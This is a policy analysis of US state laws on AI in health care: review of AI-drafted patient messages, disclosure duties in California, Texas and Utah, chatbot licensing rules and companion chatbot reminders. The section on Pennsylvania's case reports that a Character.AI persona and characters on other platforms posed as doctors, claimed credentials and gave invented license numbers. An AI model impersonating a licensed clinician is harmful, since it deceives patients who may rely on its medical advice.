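Better drafts could make patients safer even if reviewers became less careful, because the risk depends on how often drafts are wrong as well as on how often reviewers miss the errors. In a hypothetical example, if 7% of drafts were dangerous and reviewers missed two thirds of those, about 4.7% of the messages sent would be dangerous. If a newer model cut the share of dangerous drafts to 0.5%, but its polish led reviewers to miss 90% of them, the result would be 0.45%, about a tenth of the earlier risk.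 That improvement would come from the better model, not from the clinician review on which the exemption is based.

### What a clinician adds

The best argument for review is that clinicians have information about a patient that the software lacks. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) reports what staff at the Charité hospital in Berlin did with 22,157 suggested messages to kidney transplant patients. The software filled in templates that clinicians had already approved, so it had less room for error than a language model writing freely.

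Staff sent 90% of the appointment reminders unchanged. When the message concerned an abnormal reading, such as a high temperature, they sent only 16% unchanged and left 80% unused. When they edited these messages, they often mentioned earlier phone calls, asked for findings from outside doctors or made the advice more urgent. Some edits relied on knowledge of the patient's situation that the software lacked. The telemedicine team had only three main nurses, and some unused suggestions may have expired or relied on old data. Still, staff who approved everything without looking would not have treated the two kinds of message so differently.

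Evidence also suggests that doctors who deal with a patient directly keep their own judgment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. But a specialist in a consultation can question and examine the patient, while a nurse answering messages has only the message, the chart and the draft.

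Review also leaves a named person responsible for the advice, which may make that person more careful. The size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Even unreliable clinicians are probably a better check than patients. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* recommends clinician review partly because patients may not recognize flawed advice. If physicians miss two thirds of the errors, patients alerted by a label are unlikely to do better, except with errors about things they know firsthand. A patient can spot that the draft lists a drug she stopped taking in March, but she is much less likely to know that a new drug interacts with an old one.

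### What the exemption rewards

California's exemption can improve safety only if it leads clinics to review messages they would otherwise have sent unreviewed. It may change little for portal drafts, because hospitals had other reasons to require review, including professional responsibility and the limits of the software. Emory in Georgia, BJC in Missouri and the hospital in Groningen all require a clinician to review every draft before it is sent, though none of them needs to do so to avoid California's label. A California hospital that already had the same policy would avoid the label without changing how it reviews messages.

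The choice between labeling AI messages and having a clinician review them matters more when a clinic would like to send the messages automatically. Suppose a clinic wants AI to explain every routine blood test as soon as the result arrives. It can label the explanations and include contact instructions, or it can pay a nurse to approve them. If the clinic worries that patients will distrust the label, it has a reason to choose the nurse, and some patients will be safer because the nurse catches a mistake.

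A quick click qualifies a message for the exemption just as a careful check does, and it takes far less time. Saving time is one of the main reasons to buy a drafting tool, and at NYU the median saving was only 24 seconds per message, so an extra half minute of checking would have erased it. The exemption gives the nurse no incentive to take longer, though lawsuits, licensing boards and conscience may.

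This gives clinics a reason to have a licensed person review each message, but no additional reason to make sure that person finds errors. No study appears to have compared California clinics' review practices before and after the law took effect, so it is unknown whether they have responded by checking messages carefully or by approving them with little checking.

### Telling a review from a click

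Edit logs are the easiest way to find out whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. Health systems can already keep the necessary records. Chen and colleagues collected the draft and the final reply for 146,681 exchanges at Stanford, and the Groningen team timed replies from audit logs. A law could require clinics to keep each draft, the message they sent, the reviewer's name and the time spent on the review.

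These logs are easy to misread because the amount of editing doesn't show how carefully a reviewer checked the draft. One reviewer may check a good draft thoroughly and change nothing, and the Mayo clinicians thought that most of the newer drafts needed no changes. Another may rewrite the greeting but miss a wrong dose, as some of Biro's physicians evidently did. Much editing is also a matter of taste. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that even using another clinician's reply as a draft would save only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best AI drafts. A rule that required a minimum amount of editing would therefore lead to many superficial changes, such as reworded greetings.

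Trends in the logs can also be ambiguous. At the Charité, staff at first used 55–65% of the suggested reminders about missing measurements, and by the end they used more than 95%. The suggestions may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking them closely. Logs are most useful for spotting extreme cases, such as a clinician who approves 50 medication messages in ten minutes without changing a word.

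Sampled audits measure how often errors get past clinician review. A second clinician checks a random sample of sent messages against the patients' charts and records any error the first reviewer missed. The sample has to be fairly large, because serious errors should be rare. If 1% of sent messages contained one, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. Since the Mayo clinicians disagreed so often about correctness, at least two auditors should judge each suspected error.

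A clinic could get an answer faster by repeating Biro's experiment on its own staff. Each month it would place a few faulty drafts in the inbox, attached to fictitious patients so that no real patient could receive them, and count how many the reviewers corrected. Edit logs and signed statements of review cannot provide this catch rate. Staff may resent the tests. Knowing about them may also make staff more alert, which would be welcome.

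Software can also check drafts before the clinician sees them. The Stanford checker compares each draft with similar messages that the hospital's clinicians answered in the past. In a test on 100 drafts, it found 58% of the specific errors that a physician had identified, and 44% of its warnings were correct. It could direct reviewers to some omissions, but the false warnings would waste their time. Reviewers might also read less carefully when no warning appeared, which would be automation bias toward the checker.

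If the AI label had to stay on after review, like the double label that California's legislature removed in June 2024, clinics could no longer avoid mentioning AI by approving a draft. They would therefore have one less reason to approve drafts without checking them carefully. The label would not show how well anyone had checked the message, but patients could still check the details they know best. Clinics would also have less reason to pay for review if they had to label the message anyway, unless patients clearly preferred "reviewed by a nurse" to a plain AI label.

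Legislatures could also keep the exemption but let a clinic omit the label only while audits or planted errors show that its reviewers catch, say, 80% of serious mistakes. Biro's experiment suggests that many clinics might fail that test at first. They would then have to label their messages until their reviewers improved, or give those reviewers more time.

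## Texas's general notice that AI is used in care

Texas requires health care providers to tell patients in general terms that they use AI. A provider cannot avoid this duty by having a clinician review the AI's work, as it can in California. Senate Bill (SB) 1188, in force since September 1, 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis. House Bill (HB) 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has required a broader notice since January 1, 2026. It is unclear which tools require the broader notice, and one sentence in a clinic's intake forms may be enough.

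### AI used for diagnosis

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record, but they must disclose their use of AI to their patients. They must also stay within the scope of their license, comply with other laws on AI, and review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards.

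A radiologist whose software flags a possible tumor must review any AI-written report and tell the patient about the software. But the review requirement is a condition of using AI for diagnosis, so it doesn't clearly apply to a physician who uses AI only to write up visits or answer questions about refills.

SB 1188 sets no deadline, form or wording for the disclosure. Pierce (2025) notes in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, a Texas Medical Association article, that the law leaves the method open. A practice could probably comply with both laws by using one general notice that mentions diagnosis.

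### A notice borrowed from government chatbots

HB 149's notice requirement is in section 552.051 of the Business and Commerce Code, reproduced in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection*. Most of the section concerns government agencies. Under subsection (b), an agency that offers an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" must tell each consumer that she "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system," even if this is obvious. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and it may not use a "dark pattern," meaning an interface that undermines the user's choices. The agency may provide the disclosure through a hyperlink to a separate web page.

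Subsection (f) extends the duty to health care. If an AI system is "used in relation to health care service or treatment," the provider must give the patient or her representative "the disclosure under Subsection (b)." The provider must do this by the date the service is first provided, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

The required statement does not fit many of the uses that trigger it. For example, a hospital that uses AI to sort chest X-rays by urgency appears to owe each patient the disclosure under subsection (b), because it has used AI in relation to their care. The hospital would then be telling patients that they are interacting with an AI system, even though they never communicate with it.

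The mismatch arose as the bill changed. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, as first filed, placed the duty only on government agencies and allowed disclosures in health care to be made through "entry waiver forms." The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis* describes a similar provision, which allowed disclosure in the forms that patients sign at the start of service. By May 20, 2025, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a Senate committee had dropped the language on forms and written a new duty for providers, with its own deadline. The committee referred back to the statement for agencies instead of writing a new one for providers.

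### Which tools count

On the narrow reading, the duty covers only AI that a patient deals with directly. Pierce says it applies to care in which the patient "interacts with" an AI system. The law firm Epstein Becker Green similarly writes that the "same disclosure requirement" applies to agencies and health care providers.

Most other commentators read the duty more broadly. The American Medical Association says it covers AI used in a service or treatment, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* says patients must be told that AI will be used in relation to their care. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, takes a similar view in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* gives the broadest reading, saying the law could cover "virtually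 any AI system" connected with health care. Insurers and law firms have a reason to prefer a broad reading, because an unnecessary notice costs their clients almost nothing, while failing to give a required one could be expensive.

The broad reading also fits the text better. The legislature wrote "interact" for agencies but "used in relation to" for health care. It also tied the provider's deadline to the start of the service, while an agency must disclose before or during the interaction. *H.B. No. 149* defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and it requires the law to "be broadly construed." A court that adopted this reading would have to change the borrowed statement to something like "we use AI in your care."

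The best argument for the narrow reading is that only subsection (b) describes what a provider must disclose. It would be odd to penalize a hospital for not telling a patient that she was interacting with software she never encountered. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Use of AI | HB 149, narrow reading | HB 149, broad reading | SB 1188 |
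|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's chatbot answers questions about a patient's care | Notice | Notice | Only if a practitioner uses it for diagnosis or treatment recommendations |
| A nurse approves an AI draft about a refill | Probably no notice | Notice | Probably no disclosure |
| Software flags a possible tumor on a scan | No notice | Notice | Disclosure |
| An ambient scribe, which records the visit, drafts the note | Probably no notice | Notice | Only if it also suggests a diagnosis or treatment |

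Even under the broad reading, it is unclear whether software that schedules visits or prepares bills is used "in relation to" care. Consumer apps are probably not covered, because HB 149 defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides.

### One sentence in the intake forms

A clinic could probably comply by printing "We use artificial intelligence in your care" prominently on the form new patients sign. HB 149 does not require the clinic to name its tools, explain what they do, warn about errors or give a contact for questions. The final law no longer mentions forms, but it doesn't exclude them, and its deadline falls on the day new patients usually fill them in. A clinic that put the sentence deep in a consent packet would risk breaking the rule that the disclosure be conspicuous.

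A hyperlink may also be enough. A clinic could put the words "How we use AI" on its online booking page and link them to the full notice. A patient who did not click would learn only what those words told her, and the law does not require the clinic to check whether she opened the notice.

One notice per patient seems to be enough for continuing care, because the statute refers to the date the service is "first provided." Pierce gives the deadline as the "date of service or treatment," which might suggest a notice at every visit. The timing is less clear for someone who joined the practice in 2019, or for a patient whose clinic buys a new tool after she has signed. A clinic can reduce the second problem by writing its notice loosely enough to cover any tool it might buy later, so the deadline encourages vague notices.

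The Texas Medical Liability Trust offers physicians sample notices that vary in how much they reveal. One says that the patient's radiologist "may use" AI as a supportive tool and gives a contact for questions, but it doesn't tell the patient whether AI analyzed her scan. Another, for practices with several tools, refers to "certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" and promises an explanation of how the practice uses them. The trust also passes on advice from a practice managers' association that a notice should describe the tools, their uses, the data they collect and how to raise concerns. A practice that followed this advice would give patients much more information than HB 149 requires.

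Suppose a woman signs the one-sentence form in January, and in September a portal message gives her wrong advice about a drug. If she remembers the form, she knows AI could have written the message, but not whether it did or whether anyone checked the advice. The form would not have helped her choose a clinic either, because most physicians already use AI and the same sentence would be true of most practices.

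### Compared with a label on each message

A label on each message is more useful to patients than a general notice because it arrives with the advice. A patient who gets a labeled message under California's AB 3030 can question the advice before following it, whereas a Texas patient may have had her only notice months earlier. One advantage of the Texas notice's timing is that a patient who reads it at her first visit can ask the doctor about it face to face.

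At least on the broad reading, Texas providers must also disclose uses of AI that California's message label does not cover, such as software that reads scans or recommends treatment.

A California clinic can send AI-drafted messages that a clinician has approved without ever mentioning AI, whereas a Texas clinic has to mention it once, so the Texas patient is slightly better informed. If nobody reviewed the message, the California patient is much better informed.

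Patients could overlook either kind of disclosure. Someone with a chronic illness might see the same label 40 times a year and stop reading it. A single notice avoids that repetition, but the patient receives it alongside privacy policies, insurance questions and payment forms, and if she misses it she may not get another. A provider could reduce both problems by giving a general notice about background AI and labeling only the messages that no clinician has checked. HB 149 allows this combination but doesn't require it.

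### Complaints and the 60-day cure period

Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149, which expressly rules out a private right of action. This doesn't settle whether an injured patient could use a missing notice as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit.

Patients can report violations online through the Texas Attorney General's form for privacy problems, but they may hear nothing more, according to his office's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. A complaint lets the attorney general demand information about the system's purpose, data, performance and known limitations. He cannot open an investigation under HB 149 without one, though he can act on violations he discovers while investigating under other laws, according to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025). As with California's missing labels, patients who don't suspect that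 AI was used are unlikely to complain.

If the attorney general finds a violation, he must notify the provider in writing and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if the provider fixes the violation within that time and sends him a written statement that it has done so, documented the fix and changed its policies to prevent a repeat.

HB 149 does not explain how to fix a notice that is already late. A clinic would presumably send the notice to the patients it had missed and add it to the intake form. A court could decide that nothing cures a missed deadline, but this seems unlikely because the cure period would then be useless to any provider that had missed one. If a late notice does cure the violation, a clinic can wait for the attorney general's letter before sending notices and still pay no penalty. Many will comply anyway, because adding a sentence to a form is easy.

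### What a missing notice could cost

The penalties under HB 149 apply only to violations that a provider has not cured:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a written promise to the attorney general about a cure.
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable.
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

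The law doesn't specify whether a clinic that fails to notify 500 patients has committed one violation or 500. The table shows the possible penalties under each method of counting.

| Outcome | One violation in total | One violation per patient |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic cures within 60 days | $0 | $0 |
| It does not cure, and the court finds the violation curable | $10,000–$12,000 | $5 million–$6 million |
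| It does not cure, and the court finds the violation uncurable | $80,000–$200,000 | $40 million–$100 million |
| Daily penalties for a violation that continues for 90 days | $180,000–$3.6 million | $90 million–$1.8 billion |

The largest figures are implausible for a sentence missing from a form, which is an argument against counting each patient as a separate violation. Even with a single violation, ignoring the letter would cost far more than responding to it. The attorney general can also seek an injunction and recover legal costs.

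A court starts by presuming that a clinic used reasonable care. Capriglione's original bill limited this presumption to those who had complied with their duties, but the final law does not. The presumption may not help much in a case about notice, because section 552.051 requires notice regardless of how careful the clinic was.

Another defense, which could be more useful, protects a defendant from liability if it discovers the violation itself through certain routes, such as outside feedback or testing. An internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. The original bill required the defendant to discover and cure the violation, while the final text mentions only discovery. Under a literal reading, a clinic could learn from a software vendor that its notices were missing, do nothing, and still have a defense. A court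 might well reject that reading.

Licensing agencies can suspend or revoke a license, impose probation and add a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a provider is found in violation under the penalty section and the attorney general recommends sanctions. A provider that cures the violation in time therefore avoids these sanctions too.

SB 1188 has its own penalties and no cure period. A covered provider can owe up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. A radiology practice that never disclosed its diagnostic AI could therefore fix its HB 149 violation, pay nothing under that law, and still owe up to $25,000 under SB 1188 for a single knowing violation. If a court counted each of 500 patients as a separate knowing violation, the maximum would be $12.5 million.

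SB 1188 sets only maximum penalties, so a court could impose less than $5,000, although Pierce describes the penalties as ranging from $5,000 to $250,000. The $250,000 maximum applies to providers that knowingly or intentionally use protected health information for financial gain, which has little to do with a missing notice. State regulators must investigate any credible allegation of a violation, and they may suspend or revoke the license of a provider that violates the law three or more times.

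### Enforcement by late 2026

*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that no one had been sued or penalized under HB 149 by June 5, 2026. No public case over a clinic's missing AI notice appears to have followed by early December. The lack of cases is weak evidence about compliance, because a clinic that received a letter and fixed the problem within 60 days would not appear in any court record.

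Attorney General Ken Paxton has instead relied on older consumer protection law. In September 2024 he settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells generative AI for health care, over allegedly false and misleading statements about its products (Crowell & Moring, *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*). Driscoll reports that the company had to disclose how it measured accuracy and give customers documentation on training data, proper use and known limitations. A hospital could use that information to reject or restrict an unreliable tool, which a patient cannot do after reading a general notice.

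On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving and harming Texans (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The suit concerns ChatGPT's safety, including its effects on children, rather than notices from clinics. It alleges breaches of consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Enforcement may change under Nathan Johnson, who won the November election for attorney general. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that he and the incoming governor have promised more regulation and consumer protection. Johnson could enforce the notice requirement more actively, but he would still have to give each provider 60 days to fix a violation.

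He also cannot rewrite subsection (f), and the state's new AI council has no power to issue binding rules. The legislature could specify the wording of the notice when it meets in 2027. The Texas Medical Board and other regulators may be able to act sooner on diagnostic AI, because SB 1188 directs them to adopt rules where necessary. For example, they could require radiologists to state in each report whether AI analyzed that patient's scan.

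## Rules for chatbots that talk to patients

When a patient talks to a chatbot, no clinician reads its answers before the patient does. Legislatures have responded mainly by requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals, because a patient who knows she is talking to software can still believe its advice carries a doctor's authority.

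### Utah's duty to disclose

Utah began with a broad disclosure rule. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), or SB 149, required anyone providing the services of a regulated occupation to disclose prominently when a person was interacting with generative AI in those services. Regulated occupations are those that the state's Department of Commerce oversees and that require a license or state certification, including medicine, nursing, therapy and many jobs outside health care. Professionals had to disclose the AI out loud at the start of a conversation, or in writing before a written exchange. Other businesses had to disclose it only if a customer asked.

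The legislature replaced these rules a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), or SB 226, took effect on May 7, 2025. Licensed professionals now have to disclose AI only in a "high-risk" interaction, which involves at least one of the following:

- The AI collects sensitive personal information, such as health data.
- The AI gives personalized advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, including medical and mental health advice.

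Customers of other businesses must now make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with AI.

Narrowing the statute probably changed little in health care. A clinic's chatbot that asks about a cough collects health data, and one that recommends a visit gives medical advice. A chatbot that only gives the clinic's opening hours no longer needs a notice. It is less clear whether one that schedules appointments does, because the statute doesn't define health data and an appointment with an oncologist reveals something about the patient's health.

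A smaller change, to who must disclose, may matter more. The 2024 act put the duty on a "person," which in legal usage normally includes companies, while SB 226 puts it on "an individual providing services in a regulated occupation." A telehealth company could argue that the duty falls on its doctors and not on the company. A consumer app with no licensed professional behind it seems to be required, at most, to tell users it is AI when they ask, even if it gives advice about a drug dose.

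Utah also has something close to a human-review exemption. The current text of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only systems that simulate human conversation and produce unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight," so a portal reply that a nurse has read and approved is probably exempt. As in California, the statute doesn't specify how much oversight is enough.

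SB 226 added a safe harbor: the state can't take action over a failure to give a required notice if the AI itself clearly and conspicuously discloses, at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, is not human, or is an AI assistant. A chat window with "AI assistant" always visible at the top would probably qualify. This gives companies a reason to keep the label on screen even where the law would otherwise require a notice only at the start or on request.

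The safe harbor covers only the duty to disclose. A clinic whose labeled chatbot gave dangerous advice could still face a malpractice suit, because the law leaves other remedies in place. A company also can't defend itself against a consumer protection charge by arguing that the AI made the offending statement. The outcome is less clear if the label is on screen but the chatbot tells a patient that it is a human nurse. The clinic would point to the label, but a chatbot that denies being AI is hard to describe as clearly disclosing that fact throughout the conversation.

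Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It can also ask a court to make a business pay the money it received through a violation to the people injured. The statute gives patients no right to sue, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*. However, it makes every violation a deceptive practice under Utah's consumer sales law, and a patient who lost money might try to sue under that law.

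### Mental health chatbots in Utah

Utah regulates mental health chatbots separately, under HB 452 of 2025. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot if it holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, and if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Scripted meditations and tools that only connect people with human therapists are exempt. It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT, because people discuss depression with it although OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy.

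The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user can access its features, at the start of any conversation after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The most frequent users may therefore get the fewest reminders, because people who use the chatbot every day might not see the notice again after the first time unless they ask.

Other parts of HB 452 protect users whether or not they read a notice. Suppliers may not sell users' health information or what they type, and may share it only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. They also may not use conversations to target advertising for other products. If a user writes that she can't sleep, the supplier can't use that message to show her an advertisement for a sleeping aid.

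HB 452 also gives suppliers a legal reason to test their chatbots. Under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, they have a defense against certain professional licensing charges if they document how they built the chatbot, file a written safety policy with the state, and show that they were following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must describe 15 procedures, including how the supplier ensures that users understand they are talking to AI, how licensed therapists take part in development, and how the supplier responds in real time when a user is at acute risk of physical harm.

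The supplier must also test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. This would be hard to show, because the supplier would first need a good estimate of the risk in ordinary therapy. Still, a company that wants the defense has to look for dangerous answers before users see them, which it wouldn't have to do if the law only required a notice. The defense doesn't apply to an ordinary injury suit.

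### Chatbots that claim a license

California's health care licensing laws already prohibit unlicensed people from using certain titles, letters and phrases that imply a license. AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, lets the state's licensing boards enforce those prohibitions against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits wording in an AI product's advertising or output that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

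A clinic could comply with AB 3030 and still violate AB 489. Suppose its AI sends a patient an unreviewed explanation of her kidney test, with the required AI label at the top and "Dr. Lee" at the bottom. The signature implies that a physician wrote or approved the explanation. AB 489 has no exception for labeled messages, although the clinic could argue that nobody who read the label would take the signature literally. If Dr. Lee had reviewed the explanation and adopted it as her own, the signature would be accurate.

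The 2026 laws are mostly narrower. Manatt Health identifies laws in three states, Colorado, Georgia and Idaho, that prohibit chatbots from representing themselves as mental health care providers. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds Nebraska's law, which is nearly identical to Idaho's, and one in Tennessee. Tennessee's law prohibits developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system can act as a licensed mental health professional. It took effect in July 2026. Colorado's law takes effect in January 2027, and those in Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska take effect in July 2027.

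A chatbot that claimed to be a cardiologist would not violate a ban limited to mental health. Manatt Health found that, by mid-2026, no state had passed any of the broader bills on posing as a licensed health care provider. Delaware's HB 191 comes close. It bars nonhuman entities from using the protected titles of physicians, physician assistants and nurses, according to Silverboard and colleagues.

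These rules on titles don't improve the advice, because a company can remove "doctor" from its chatbot's name and leave the answers unchanged. Seven states had gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Pennsylvania is testing whether its existing medical licensing law prohibits a chatbot from posing as a doctor. On May 1, 2026, the state sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets users create AI characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes what a state investigator found on the platform.

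The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, which the site described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

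The chatbot also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to have practiced for seven years. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state's Medical Practice Act prohibits anyone without a license from practicing medicine or attempting to offer to practice it. A court can stop a violation without evidence that it injured anyone, so the state doesn't have to show that Emilie harmed a patient. The state has asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to Health Law Advisor's *Emilie Is Not a Psychiatrist*, the state wants to stop the company from offering characters that claim to be health care professionals.

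Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional. A spokesperson quoted by Legal Reader said every chat has prominent disclaimers that a character is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. According to a summary by the law firm Dechert, the company argues that a user who has been told this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what the character said.

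That argument would be more useful against a patient suing for deception than against a state that doesn't need to prove anyone relied on Emilie. But the disclaimers could still help the company argue that no one offered to practice medicine, just as an actor playing a doctor doesn't offer to. The comparison is weak because actors don't ask audience members about their symptoms and offer to assess them for medication. It may also help the company that a user created Emilie, although the company's model produced the license number.

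Characters on several chatbot platforms have claimed to be doctors. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes conversations between a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA and characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. The reporter chose a ready-made doctor or wrote a description that would produce one, then presented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on all five sites gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted. Because the reporter set out to find or create a doctor, the test doesn't show how often users encounter such claims by accident.

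When Manatt Health reviewed the case in mid-2026, no court had ruled that Character Technologies broke the law, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The company may also be in bankruptcy. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's list of cases, includes a Chapter 11 case for it as of October 25. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania could probably continue its case.

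If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use their own licensing laws the same way. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already warned Character.AI and 12 other companies that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal, according to Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor*. Private plaintiffs have also accused OpenAI of unlicensed practice, including in a case described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

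A New York bill, S7263A, would not let chatbot operators avoid liability under the bill by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. It passed the state senate on May 26, 2026, and then went to the Assembly. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The bill is compatible with Utah's safe harbor for companies that display a label, because the safe harbor excuses only a failure to disclose, and the New York bill concerns what the chatbot does after disclosing.

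### Reminders on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant. They matter to health because users tell them about loneliness, depression and thoughts of suicide, and because they can also play a doctor, as Emilie did.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user that it isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours while the conversation continues. A hospital chatbot that only handles customer service is exempt. New York's law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires reminders that the chatbot isn't human for adults too, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues.

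Manatt Health reports that six of the eight chatbot laws enacted in the first half of 2026 require more frequent or persistent disclosure when the user is a minor or the chatbot simulates a human companion.

The number of notices depends heavily on which rule applies. The table is based on an adult who starts using a chatbot, talks to it for 20 minutes a day for 30 days, and never asks whether it is AI.

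| Rule | Notices required in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Utah, high-risk chatbot in a licensed therapist's practice | 30, one before each conversation |
| Utah, consumer mental health chatbot | 1, before she first uses it |
| New York, companion chatbot | 30, one a day |
| California's SB 243, companion chatbot | None if a reasonable person would already know it is AI |

This user would never see a three-hour reminder, because none of her conversations lasts that long. The reminder applies to very long sessions, when users may be most absorbed and perhaps most in need of a break.

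Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, have argued that requiring companion chatbots to remind users that they're talking to software may not help those users and could harm some of them. People who seek out a companion chatbot usually know that it is software, so a reminder gives them little new information. Some confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Reminding an isolated person that her main source of support isn't human could make her lonelier when she most needs help.

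Laestadius and Bishop draw part of their evidence from an earlier study with other researchers, *Too human and not human enough* (2022), which analyzed 582 posts from an online forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt they had to look after its needs and feelings, even though they were posting in a forum about a chatbot. This is good evidence that people can know a chatbot is AI and still become attached to it. The study didn't test reminders, so it isn't evidence that they cause harm, and people who post in such a forum may differ from other users.

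The concern about harm is therefore plausible but largely untested, and so is the benefit legislators expect. A useful trial would randomly vary how often users see reminders and measure their loneliness, their time on the chatbot and whether they contact other people.

Supporters of reminders can reply that young children, people with dementia and people with delusions may lose track of what they are talking to, and that a single notice at sign-up won't help them for long. The suggestion to take a break could also help people who know the chatbot is software. Both are reasons to give reminders to particular users or during long sessions, rather than the same message to everyone.

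Any fixed schedule can deliver a reminder at a bad time. For example, a user might write that she wants to die a minute before the three-hour reminder that she is talking to a machine. A better rule might let the chatbot postpone the reminder while it connects her with a person.

Of the requirements in these laws, crisis referral is the most likely to put a user in touch with a person. SB 243 requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to Manatt Health, six of the eight chatbot laws enacted by mid-2026 require operators to detect signs of a mental health crisis and respond appropriately, such as by referring the user to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

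A crisis referral gives users something specific to do, unlike a reminder that they are talking to AI. But the system has to recognize the crisis, and the user has to call. Recognizing it can be hard because a suicidal user may never mention suicide and may write only that her family will soon be better off. Operators can at least test their detection with sample conversations before release, as Utah's safety policies for mental health chatbots would require in some form.

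Some companion chatbot laws let injured users sue, which is unusual among disclosure mandates. Under California's SB 243, they can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Silverboard and colleagues report that Oregon's law, effective January 1, 2027, also lets users sue and requires operators to report certain safety incidents. Operators in either state therefore have a financial reason to make their crisis protocols work.

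### AI phone calls

Federal law often requires callers to get a patient's consent before using an AI voice, but it doesn't generally require them to disclose that the voice is AI. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A clinic therefore needs a patient's prior consent to call her with one, unless the call is for an emergency or an exemption applies.

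Clinics can get consent easily because the FCC has treated patients who give a health care provider their phone number as agreeing to calls about their care, within limits. A separate exemption allows some calls to cell phones without consent, such as appointment reminders and lab results, if the patient isn't charged for them. These calls can last no more than a minute, so the exemption suits recorded reminders better than conversations with an AI agent.

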